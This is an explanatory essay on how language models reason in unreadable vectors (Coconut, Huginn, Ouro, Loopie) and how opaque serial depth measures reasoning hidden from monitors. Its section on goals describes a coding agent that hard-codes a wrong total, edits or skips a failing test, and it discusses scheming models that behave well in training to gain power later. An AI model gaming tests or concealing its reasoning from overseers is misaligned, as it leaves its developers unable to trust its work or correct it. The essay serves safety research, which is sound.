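# Reasoning in continuous latent vectors and the formation of AI goals

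## Background on written reasoning, training and goals

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary words. Some newer designs do part of this reasoning in long lists of numbers that no one can read as text. If a model stops reasoning in words, do different goals form in it, or do its goals only become harder to see?

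Most of the newer designs are research prototypes, but one may already be in commercial use. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The report relies on an anonymous source, and OpenAI's chief scientist did not deny it.

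### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 500-token answer takes 500 forward passes.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of similar layers. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. Each layer then works on these vectors in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can pick up which noun "it" refers to. A feed-forward step then does further computation on each position separately. Written out for the vector *h*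 at one position, a layer does this:

```
h  ←  h + Attention(h here and at all earlier positions)
h  ←  h + FeedForward(h)
```

The plus signs mean that both steps add their results to the vector rather than replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

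GLM-5.3, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 78 layers and a vector of 6,144 numbers, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers. Model builders have since added a great deal of width, data and computing power, but not many more layers.

### Why hard problems need written steps

A transformer does many computations in parallel within each layer, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. A step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer, so a long enough chain of these steps needs more layers than the model has.

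Attention to earlier tokens does not remove the limit, because information inside the network only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 40 at a new position can draw on what layer 39 produced at an earlier position, but not on what layer 78 produced there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that information can return to the bottom layer only through a written token. The model outputs an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input, and the next forward pass can use every layer to process it. Researchers call the text that a model writes for itself in this way its chain of thought.

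Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed the effect in a clean setting. One of their tasks resembles a shell game with five cups, in which the model receives a series of shuffles and has to work out the final arrangement. A solver can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results, and so on, but a longer series needs more rounds of merging. If a standard conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle series of every length without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch under several conditions. In one, the model learned to write down the arrangement after each shuffle before answering. In another, it was trained on the same intermediate arrangements as extra correct answers, but could not write them out and read them back.

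Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 per cent, the same as random guessing among five options. Only the models that wrote the steps solved the task well. The condition with the extra answers served as a control, showing that the gain did not come merely from richer training data. The models needed somewhere to store the intermediate results. On a different task, adding up numbers and taking the remainder after division by seven, shallow models did reasonably well without writing steps, at least on inputs of moderate length. That task suits parallel work because sums can be split into parts and combined in any order.

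The same researchers proved a general version. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, which a circuit of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of parallel stages, however long the input. This class does not even include deciding whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If the model may write *T* intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per token, and after each token it can use all its layers again to compute the next. Li and colleagues use this to explain an older finding that models gain nothing from printing a row of dots before they answer, since the dots take up time but carry no intermediate results.

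These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. They do not quantify what a 78-layer model can do with a short problem, which is quite a lot. Adding layers also helps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that models whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length can solve some problems that no model with a fixed number of layers can, such as checking whether two points in a network of links are connected. Writing is therefore one way to get more sequential steps, and the one today's models mostly use.

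In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass. They base this on a standard mathematical model of planning, in which each action changes the situation that the next action has to deal with. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve planning problems of this kind in general.

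### What the two stages of training teach

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. Developers set them in two main stages.

The first is pretraining. The model receives a very large body of text, most of it by human authors, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable, in order to maximise the sum of log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens) over the whole body of text. Good prediction takes grammar, facts and some grasp of how people argue, plan, make excuses and change their minds, because the text is full of people doing these things. Pretraining can thus teach a model how people with many different goals behave, from detectives to swindlers, but it rewards the model only for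 predicting text, not for achieving any of those goals. After pretraining alone, a model continues a text in whatever manner the text suggests.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored, and the algorithm makes the kinds of token sequence that scored well more likely. For several years the scores came mainly from human ratings, or from a second model trained to predict them. Training for recent reasoning models relies heavily on whether the attempt succeeded, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer or a program ran. Korbak and colleagues regard this as a real change, because under the older method nearly all the pressure on a model came from material that people had produced or judged. When only the outcome is scored, no person has to approve of the steps, and training shapes the chain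 of thought only through its contribution to a good final result.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes can teach a model things that no author wrote down, such as how long to persist with a failing approach or when to check a result again. It can also teach a model to exploit flaws in the scoring. It cannot distinguish between two ways of behaving that always earn the same score. Because it starts from a pretrained model and can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, pretraining strongly influences what it finds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, and they warn that this may change if developers greatly scale up that training.

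### Goals, reflexes and stated intentions

Here, a goal is an outcome that a model's behaviour is organised to bring about across varied situations. This definition is about what the model does and would do, and it applies whether or not the model has experiences or desires in the human sense. "Wants" below is shorthand for this pattern of behaviour.

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. If one is rewarded in training whenever a project's automatic tests pass, its goal might be to make the tests pass or to make the program work. On most jobs nobody could tell which goal it had, because fixing the program is the normal way to get the tests to pass.

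An agent that wants the tests to pass and an agent that wants the program to work will behave differently when a test is wrong. Suppose a test for an invoice calculator expects a total of 119 when the correct total is 120. The first agent will make the program return 119 for that one invoice. If it can't, it will edit the test, and if the test file is locked, it will look for a way to skip the test. The second agent will leave the calculation alone and tell the user that the test is wrong. Each agent changes its methods as the obstacles change but keeps pursuing the same result, which is why that result is called its goal.

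A reflex lacks this flexibility. An agent may have learned to rerun the tests after every edit only because that sequence of commands often preceded a reward. In a project with no tests, it still issues the command, gets an error and carries on, without adjusting its behaviour to reach any outcome.

A stated intention is also distinct from a goal. An agent may write in its chain of thought that it will make sure the program works, and this is often good evidence about its goal. Korbak and colleagues note that models which exploit flaws in their scoring frequently write so openly, in phrases like "Let's hack". But an agent can also write that it will make sure the program works and then hard-code 119 two lines later. When an agent's stated intention conflicts with its pattern of behaviour, its goal is the one that fits the behaviour.

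*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two difficulties with judging goals by behaviour. First, a lack of skill can look like the lack of a goal, as when an agent wants a program to work but cannot find the bug. Second, a model with an undesirable goal may behave well for as long as good behaviour serves that goal. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors.

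*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more radical objection. It argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that attributing a goal to a system only reports how well some formal model of an agent fits it. According to the paper, probes don't avoid this problem, because someone still has to decide what the internal states mean. The objection is fair, but it is weaker against a definition meant for prediction. Anyone who says the coding agent's goal is to pass tests is making a prediction about the invoice calculator that can turn out to be wrong.

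Under the behavioural definition, two models that would act alike in every situation have the same goals, even if one reasons in English and the other in vectors. Switching to vectors therefore changes which goals form only if it changes what the model would do in at least one situation, tested or not.

### Misalignment and scheming

A model is misaligned when it has goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. A model that has the intended goals but fails to achieve them is unreliable rather than misaligned. The agent whose goal is to make the tests pass is misaligned in a small way, and a careful reviewer would probably catch it. Misalignment becomes dangerous when a capable model has goals it could best achieve by working against the people in charge of it.

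Scheming means performing well in training or tests to protect or advance a hidden goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word more narrowly, for models that aim at high reward as a way to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and care about something beyond the task in front of it. The test-passing agent does neither, and cheats only to get the immediate result it wanted from the start. Carlsmith also notes that a schemer has extra reasoning to do, since it must work out when good behaviour serves its goal and watch for chances to defect. He suggests that developers could make this extra reasoning a greater disadvantage by forcing models to reason on scratch-pads that people can read.

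### Credence

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, based on how confident they are given what they know. People can assign credences to events that will happen only once or have never happened before. Two informed people can hold different credences in the same claim, but each should raise theirs when they learn something that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

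Many probability estimates about AI are conditional, meaning they hold only under stated assumptions. Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance of scheming. His estimate assumes that developers train a somewhat better than human-level model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, using pretraining and then reinforcement learning from human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks. Someone who accepts that figure but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance of anyone building such a model in that way would get a 15 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.25) that somebody builds it and it schemes. Because the estimate assumes a particular training method, and Carlsmith wrote before reasoning models trained heavily on task outcomes became common, it does not automatically apply to those models, and still less to models that reason in vectors.

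## How models that reason in vectors work

An ordinary transformer computes in vectors, but it has to turn the result into a token before its bottom layer can use it. Latent reasoning designs relax this requirement in different ways, so that a model can keep intermediate results in vectors without writing them out. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the top layer's output vector back to the bottom layer as the next input. Huginn, a model by researchers in Tübingen, Maryland and California, runs the same few layers many times before it produces each token.

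In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey work in which language models use unwritten vectors for memory, for controlling robots and for passing information to other models, as well as for reasoning. They argue that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text coherent, and that turning a vector into a token loses detail. Both points are plausible, but neither guarantees that a model will reason better without the words, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

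### Coconut: feeding the last vector back in

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", on GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in versions of up to 1.5 billion weights.

The model first reads the question as usual. A marker then switches it into latent mode. Where an ordinary model would now pick a token from its top vector *h*, Coconut uses *h* itself as the next input:

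```
written reasoning:   next input = e(token picked from h)
Coconut:             next input = h
```

Here *e* stands for the lookup from a token to its input vector. If the question ends at position *i*, the model's inputs up to a later position *t* in latent mode are

```
e(x₁), e(x₂), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁
```

A second marker switches the model back, and it writes its answer in words. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decided when to leave latent mode, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, so they used that.

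The model passes the whole top vector from one position to the next without converting it to a word. Attention to earlier positions works as before. With six vectors in a row, the model can run all its layers seven times before it has to produce a word.

A pretrained model has never received its own top vector as an input, so it has to learn what to do with one. Hao and colleagues taught it in stages, starting from examples with written solutions and replacing the steps from the front. With two vectors per step, a three-step maths problem goes through these forms:

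```
start:     question | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | answer
stage 1:   question | v v | step 2 | step 3 | answer
stage 2:   question | v v v v | step 3 | answer
stage 3:   question | v v v v v v | answer
```

At each stage the training loss counts only the text that remains after the vectors. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage *k*, for a solution of *M* steps, as the average of

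```
− log p(steps k+1 … M | question, hₖ)
```

The same paper describes the vector as a compressed form of the steps it replaced. Hao and colleagues are more careful, noting that the loss does not require the vector to preserve the deleted words. The loss is low if the vector helps the model predict what comes next, so the model could learn an intermediate result that differs from anything in the original solution.

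The results depend heavily on the task. GSM8k is a set of grade-school maths problems. ProsQA is a logic test that Hao and colleagues made, in which the model must find a path through a web of statements about invented categories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 under different kinds of training.

| Training | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
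| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, filler tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Vectors from the start, without stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Question and answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Coconut became known for beating written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, a logic test. But a model trained in the same stages with meaningless filler tokens instead of vectors did almost as well, and so did one with nothing in place of the missing steps. The gain therefore seems to come from gradually removing the written steps, and hardly at all from the vectors.

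The maths results are better evidence that the vectors help the model reach correct answers. Accuracy was ten points higher with vectors than with filler tokens, and it rose steadily as Hao and colleagues increased the number of vectors per step from zero to one to two. Written reasoning was still clearly more accurate, though it used about 25 tokens per problem against roughly 8 for Coconut, counting each vector as a token.

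Hao and colleagues also think that the vectors let the model consider several lines of reasoning at once. In one ProsQA puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories, and each leads to others. When the researchers made the model switch to words after its first vector, it gave the category "lempus" the highest probability, 33 per cent. After the second vector, it gave 87 per cent to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. A model that reasons in text would have had to write down one branch and continue from it. The example suggests that the model does something like a parallel search in the vectors. Given its score with filler tokens, however, it does not need vectors for the search to succeed.

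### Huginn: looping a block of layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn from scratch, with 3.5 billion weights and 800 billion tokens of text. It is a looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, which means that it applies the same layers several times before producing a token. The model has only eight layers in three groups. Two layers at the bottom (*P*) read the text in, four in the middle (*R*) form the loop, and two at the top (*C*) turn the result into probabilities for the next token:

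```
e   =  P(x)
s₀  =  random numbers
sᵢ  =  R(e, sᵢ₋₁)     for i = 1, 2, …, r
p   =  C(sᵣ)
```

The vector *s* is the model's working state, and each loop revises it. Each loop also takes in the text *e* again, because otherwise the outcome would depend only on the starting state. With *r* = 32 loops, the model runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers for each token, although it stores only eight.

Geiping and colleagues trained their model with a random number of loops for each batch of text, averaging about 32. Most draws fell below the average and a few went far above it, so the model learned to predict sensibly after few loops or many. To save memory, they sent the correction signal back through only the last eight loops.

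Huginn does not normally carry its working state from one token to the next. After producing a token, it discards the final state and starts the next position from new random numbers. Attention can still use the vectors at earlier positions, as in any transformer, but the result of the last loop returns to the first layer only as a token. Huginn therefore works like a very deep ordinary model that reuses its layers. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each position from the final state of the previous one, much as Coconut does. Although they had not trained the model for this, it settled on its predictions one or two loops sooner.

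Users can choose the number of loops at test time. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Geiping and colleagues tested the model on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It got 28.0 per cent right with 4 loops, 35.2 with 8, 37.7 with 16 and 38.2 with 32, compared with 25 for guessing. When the researchers let the model stop once its prediction was barely changing, it used on average 3.5 more loops for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

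Loops made a larger difference in arithmetic. On GSM8k, the model solved between 35 and 42 per cent of the problems with 32 loops, depending on how the scoring matched answers, and almost none with a single loop. But the prompts contained worked examples and the model could write out steps, so the score comes from loops and written reasoning together. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on GSM8k with written steps suppressed. Additional loops then helped only marginally, and the model scored far below other models that used a chain of thought.

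Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn without the loop, using the same data and the same number of weights. After 180 billion tokens, this version solved about 2 per cent of GSM8k problems, while Huginn solved 9 or 10 per cent. But Huginn did far more computing per token, roughly as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. The comparison therefore shows that loops add ability to a model of fixed size, but not whether they are a good use of computing power. Huginn is still weak in absolute terms. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), which tests a way of speeding up looped models, leaves out competition mathematics and a hard knowledge test because Huginn scores near chance on both.

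### How much more a vector can carry than a word

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, about as much as 17 answers to yes-or-no questions. The residual stream holds thousands of numbers. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, or 2¹⁶, so one token carries at most 16 bits. Its vector has 5,280 numbers. In the 16-bit number format that Geiping and colleagues mainly used, the vector has room for 5,280 × 16 = 84,480 bits, in theory 5,280 times as much as a token.

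The usable capacity is much smaller, because information in a vector counts only if later layers can use it. Two vectors that differ in the last digits of a few numbers will nearly always lead to the same next step. For example, Huginn's random starting state contains tens of thousands of bits of noise, but Geiping and colleagues found that the model follows similar paths from different starting states. The loop erases most of those bits; otherwise, the answer would depend on chance.

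A model must also learn to use the capacity of its vectors. In one of Huginn's early training runs, the vectors were as wide as in the final model, but the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so its predictions were equally good after one loop and after 32. Coconut's maths results suggest the same. The model with written steps solved more problems than the one using vectors, even though 25 tokens carry at most about 415 bits (16.6 bits each), a small fraction of the nominal capacity of six vectors.

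The figure for tokens is also too high, because many words are easy to guess from the ones before them and so add little information. But written tokens accumulate, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens can carry up to 166,000 bits, and the model can look back at any part of it. The comparison also covers only the route from the last layer back to the first, and leaves out the full vectors that attention passes between positions.

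A vector can very probably carry more than a word, but the ratio of 5,000 to one is an upper limit set by the number format. It doesn't measure how much more thinking fits between two words.

### Why recurrence across positions slows pretraining

In ordinary pretraining, the whole text is available from the start. The model can run its first layer on every position of a 4,096-token passage (the length used for Huginn) at once, then its second layer on all of them, and so on. It predicts the next token at every position, and no prediction depends on another because the correct tokens are already in the input. Modern chips are fast largely because they do so much of this work in parallel.

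Coconut breaks this arrangement because each vector must come out of the model before the next can go in. Hao and colleagues therefore needed *n* + 1 forward passes in sequence to train on an example with *n* vectors. Storing earlier results saves them from repeating work, but the passes must still run one after another, which they identify as a problem for future research.

Feeding vectors forward is practical when a model uses six per problem. If a model fed its top vector forward at every position of a 4,096-token passage, it would have to run all its layers 4,096 times in sequence, where an ordinary model needs one pass. The total arithmetic might be similar, but most of the hardware would sit idle. Recurrent neural networks, an older design, had the same drawback. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that they carry a hidden state from one word to the next, while a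 looped transformer repeats its layers at each position and uses attention to exchange information between positions.

Looping therefore keeps the parallelism. All 4,096 positions go through the first loop together, then the second, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of loops and not on the length of the text. The extra loops add arithmetic, but the model can use the hardware fully while doing it.

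Researchers use the word "neuralese" for latent reasoning in long recurrent chains with no readable steps in between. If a model used such chains throughout pretraining, it would have to process positions one after another instead of in parallel. This is less of an obstacle in reinforcement learning, where a model already generates its attempts one position at a time, although the correction signal would still have to pass back through the whole chain. A developer could pretrain a model in the normal parallel way and add recurrence across positions later, as Hao and colleagues did on a very small scale.

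### From 32 loops to two

More recent looped models are far more capable than Huginn and use far fewer loops. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, present Ouro, which the Chinese company ByteDance developed with several universities. It comes in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro sends each token through its entire stack *M* four times:

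```
next-token probabilities = output(M(M(M(M(embed(x))))))
```

After each loop, a small gate estimates whether another one is worthwhile. The model can make a next-token prediction after every loop, and the training loss averages the errors ℓ of these predictions, weighted by the probability *p* of stopping at each:

```
loss = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄ − β × (spread of p)
```

The last term rewards the gate for spreading its choices across the loops. Without it, the gate drifts towards always using the deepest loop, because the loops it selects most often receive the most training and improve fastest. According to Raschka, Ouro's public code runs all four loops before selecting an output, so the gate doesn't currently save any computation there.

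The smaller Ouro model scored 82.4 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while Alibaba's 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 59.6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Ouro scored 67.4 and Qwen3 scored 73.2. This fits a separate experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which found that looped and ordinary models store about the same amount of knowledge per weight, roughly two bits, but that looped models are better at combining facts. But the larger Ouro model did worse than an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on the 2025 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, solving 50.3 per cent of problems on the first attempt compared with 66.7.

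Loopie, described in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses only two loops. Its main version has 20 billion weights, of which about 2 billion are active for any one token. Ouro runs through all its layers before starting again (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3), whereas Loopie runs each layer twice before moving to the next (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). Loopie's order is easier to spread over many chips, and in a test on the smaller Loopie model it gave better results after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

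Gao and colleagues asked whether a looped model outperforms an ordinary model trained with the same compute, which earlier comparisons had left open. A model that loops *N* times takes about *N* times as much compute to train, so it should be compared with a larger ordinary model. By that standard, Ouro's larger version should be compared with an ordinary model of 10.4 billion weights, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The ordinary model compared with Loopie had 30 billion weights and took equally long per training step. Loopie lagged behind it for the first 600 billion tokens, then overtook it and stayed ahead until the run ended at 800 billion.

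The match was in time rather than computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Loopie performed about 42 per cent more nominal computation per token. It made up the time because a model with fewer stored layers needs less memory and can process larger batches. The result therefore depends partly on hardware and software, though they report similar efficiency gains on several types of chip.

The choice of two loops follows from the same budget. In their tests the benefit of looping, relative to adding new layers, was greatest at two loops and shrank after that. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found a regularity that helps to explain why. Its researchers looped a four-layer model between 1 and 12 times, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total depth *D*:

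```
accuracy = α log(D) + β
```

Under this rule every doubling brings the same gain, but each takes more computation than the last. Going from one loop to two adds one pass through the layers, and going from 16 to 32 adds 16. On the science questions above, Huginn's gain per doubling instead shrank, from 7.2 points for the first to 0.5 for the last. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from more loops, in a comparison of seven looping designs with 70 to 500 million weights.

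Training also becomes less stable with many loops. Zhu and colleagues started Ouro with eight, saw sudden jumps in the training loss, and cut the number to four. They suspect that small disturbances grow as the correction signal passes through the same layers repeatedly. *Loop-μP* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that successive loops tend to change the residual stream in the same direction, while distant layers in an ordinary model change it in largely unrelated directions. Eight equal changes in the same direction add up to eight times the length of one, compared with about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) when the directions are unrelated. Designers therefore have to make each loop's change smaller when they add loops.

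Loop counts fell because the aim changed. Huginn was an academic test of how far looping could go, while Ouro and Loopie had to perform well enough against good ordinary models to justify the computation they used. Model growth does not fully explain the drop, since Ouro is smaller than Huginn and Loopie uses only about 2 billion weights per token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice for the same reason. According to Raschka, its developers found that a third pass helped a little, but not enough to justify the extra computation. He thinks GPT-6 Astra probably loops its layers too, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

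### What shapes the vectors in training

Nobody can write down the correct vector for a step of reasoning, so none of these designs trains its vectors to match a reference vector. Training instead scores tokens that the model predicts or writes, and passes the correction back through the network to the vectors that led to them. What the vectors come to contain therefore depends on which tokens training scores and how it scores them.

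| Design | Latent steps | What a new position starts from | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | up to 6 vectors in a row | the previous top vector | remaining written steps and the answer |
| Huginn | about 32 loops on average | the latest token and a random state | next token |
| Ouro | 4 loops | the latest token | next token, then examples of written reasoning |
| Loopie | 2 loops | the latest token | next token, then written answers, then reward for correct results |

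Coconut needs written reasoning steps to learn what to put in its vectors, even though training eventually removes those steps. Without the training stages that begin from written solutions, it scored 14.4 per cent in maths, slightly worse than a model trained only on questions and answers.

Huginn doesn't need worked solutions of this kind because its loops learn from predicting ordinary text, though Geiping and colleagues chose a mixture heavy in code and mathematics and included some instructions with responses. During training, any loop may be the last, so the state has to stay close to something the top layers can turn into a plausible next word. Ouro's loss has a similar effect because it scores a prediction after every loop.

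Zhu and colleagues then trained Ouro on 8.3 million further examples, mostly written solutions in mathematics and code. They also tried reinforcement learning in two ways, and neither improved the model. The first let the model stop early, which does not suit the usual software because it assumes that every token takes the same path through the network. The second fixed the number of loops at four. Training then ran normally, but such small models may have had little left to learn after so many examples.

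Loopie is the only one of the four models whose final version was trained with task reward. After pretraining, Gao and colleagues trained it on 2 trillion tokens of supervised text, then rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and later for programs that passed their tests. The scored responses can be up to 64,000 tokens long. The reward training changes the looped layers, but Loopie's long chain of thought is still in words, and it runs each layer only twice per token. None of the four models has been trained with task reward over a long chain of vectors.

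## How much a model can think without writing

Every language model does part of its thinking without writing it down, since even an ordinary one computes through all its layers before it produces each word. Huginn runs 132 layers per token, while the far larger GLM-5.3 runs 78. Latent reasoning is therefore a matter of degree, and comparing designs requires measuring how far a model can compute between one readable word and the next.

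### Counting the steps between readable words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computing steps a model can perform without passing through something people can read. The number of layers gives a first approximation, but one design may do much more work per layer than another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the whole network down into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They count every operation in a chain where each needs the previous result, but count independent operations as one step because these can run in parallel.

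Their paper works through a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four units each, and puts out one number:

```
hidden layer 1:   multiply (1) + activation (1)                          = 2
hidden layer 2:   multiply (1) + add four numbers (2) + activation (1)   = 4
output:           multiply (1) + add four numbers (2)                    = 3
total depth                                                              = 9
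```

Adding four numbers takes two steps because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, so summing a vector of 4,096 numbers takes only 12. Making a model wider therefore adds very few sequential steps.

For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the tokens as readable and look for the longest path between two readable points. Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit, within a size limit, that computes the same function. Without that limit, every model would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table could hold all its answers. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they rise from 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the version with 27 billion, a 2.6-fold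 increase for 27 times as many weights.

Some large models are quite shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that estimates depth automatically and applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The model had 91 billion weights, 11 billion of them active, and an estimated depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, so the comparison is weak evidence about how using experts affects depth.

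Changing a model's design affects depth much more than changing its size does. The next table gives the depth for several designs, up to a constant factor, where *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the width of the vectors and *T* is the number of tokens or latent steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent blocks that pass a state from one token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
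| Top vector fed back to the bottom layer, as in Coconut | L × T × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between conversations | no fixed limit |

In an ordinary transformer, the longest chain of computation the model can carry out without writing grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so even a very long chain of thought hardly adds to it. In a model with recurrent blocks, information can move up through the layers or sideways to the next token, but never back down, so the longest chain grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Coconut feeds its vectors back into the bottom layer at every step. Information can then pass through all the layers each time, and the longest chain grows with the number of layers multiplied by the number of steps.

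### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by checking whether the text is enough to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or by looking at what training rewarded the text for.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops the idea about training into a rule that a developer can apply before building a model. Tokens count as readable if the model learned to produce them in pretraining on material that people understand, which may include code and images. The developer must also not have added outputs beyond those tokens, or modified the model to use them as a code for some other kind of data.

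Coconut's vectors fail this test. Newly invented tokens with no human meaning also fail, although they are as discrete as words, and so does an average of several tokens' vectors, because pretraining doesn't include such averages. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes, however odd the text becomes. A model's chain of thought can therefore decay into gibberish while its official depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately accept this drawback, because ignoring such changes lets them compute the depth from the model's design and training plan alone.

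For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, they give the approximation

```
depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)
```

where the brackets mean rounding up. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown slowly for years.

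Two recent Chinese models stand out from the trend. Kimi-K3 has more depth per layer because some of its layers update a running state from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues find that somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they attribute this to their own definition of depth, because the extra depth comes from a long chain of operations that each take very little compute. A high score can therefore reflect either a lot of hidden reasoning or just the way depth is defined.

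Readable text does not guarantee a low figure either. The full-bandwidth transformer, a research design from 2026, passes a vector forward alongside each token. These vectors form an unreadable path through the whole context. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several passes, and it also carries vectors from one pass to the next. Sheffield and colleagues class both as deep.

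### From one pass to a thousand

In his post *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, the safety researcher Fabien Roger proposes that a model no longer relies mainly on text when it performs 100,000 serial operations without passing information through words that make sense to at least some readers. The words need not faithfully describe the reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) reports that Roger puts one forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 operations, so a model could loop through a pass of that length 250 times before reaching the threshold.

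GPT-3 has 96 layers, so Roger's count comes to about four operations per layer. He must be counting a whole matrix multiplication as a single operation. If we count five operations per layer, a similar model with 94 layers has 94 × 5 = 470 serial operations in one forward pass, or 940 if every layer runs twice.

| What the 94-layer model does between readable tokens | Serial operations |
|---|---|
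| One ordinary forward pass | 470 |
| 2 loops | 940 |
| 4 loops | 1,880 |
| 21 loops | 9,870 |
| 213 loops | 100,110 |
| 1,000 passes with the top vector fed back each time | 470,000 |

The model would need about 213 loops to reach Roger's threshold. A limit of 10,000 would allow about 21 loops. By the same count, Huginn, with 132 layers at 32 loops, performs 660 operations per token, which is less depth than this model would have with two loops, even though Huginn's design looks radical. Loopie's two loops fall well short of either limit. Each vector adds another full pass to Coconut, so a scaled-up version would cross Roger's threshold at 213 passes.

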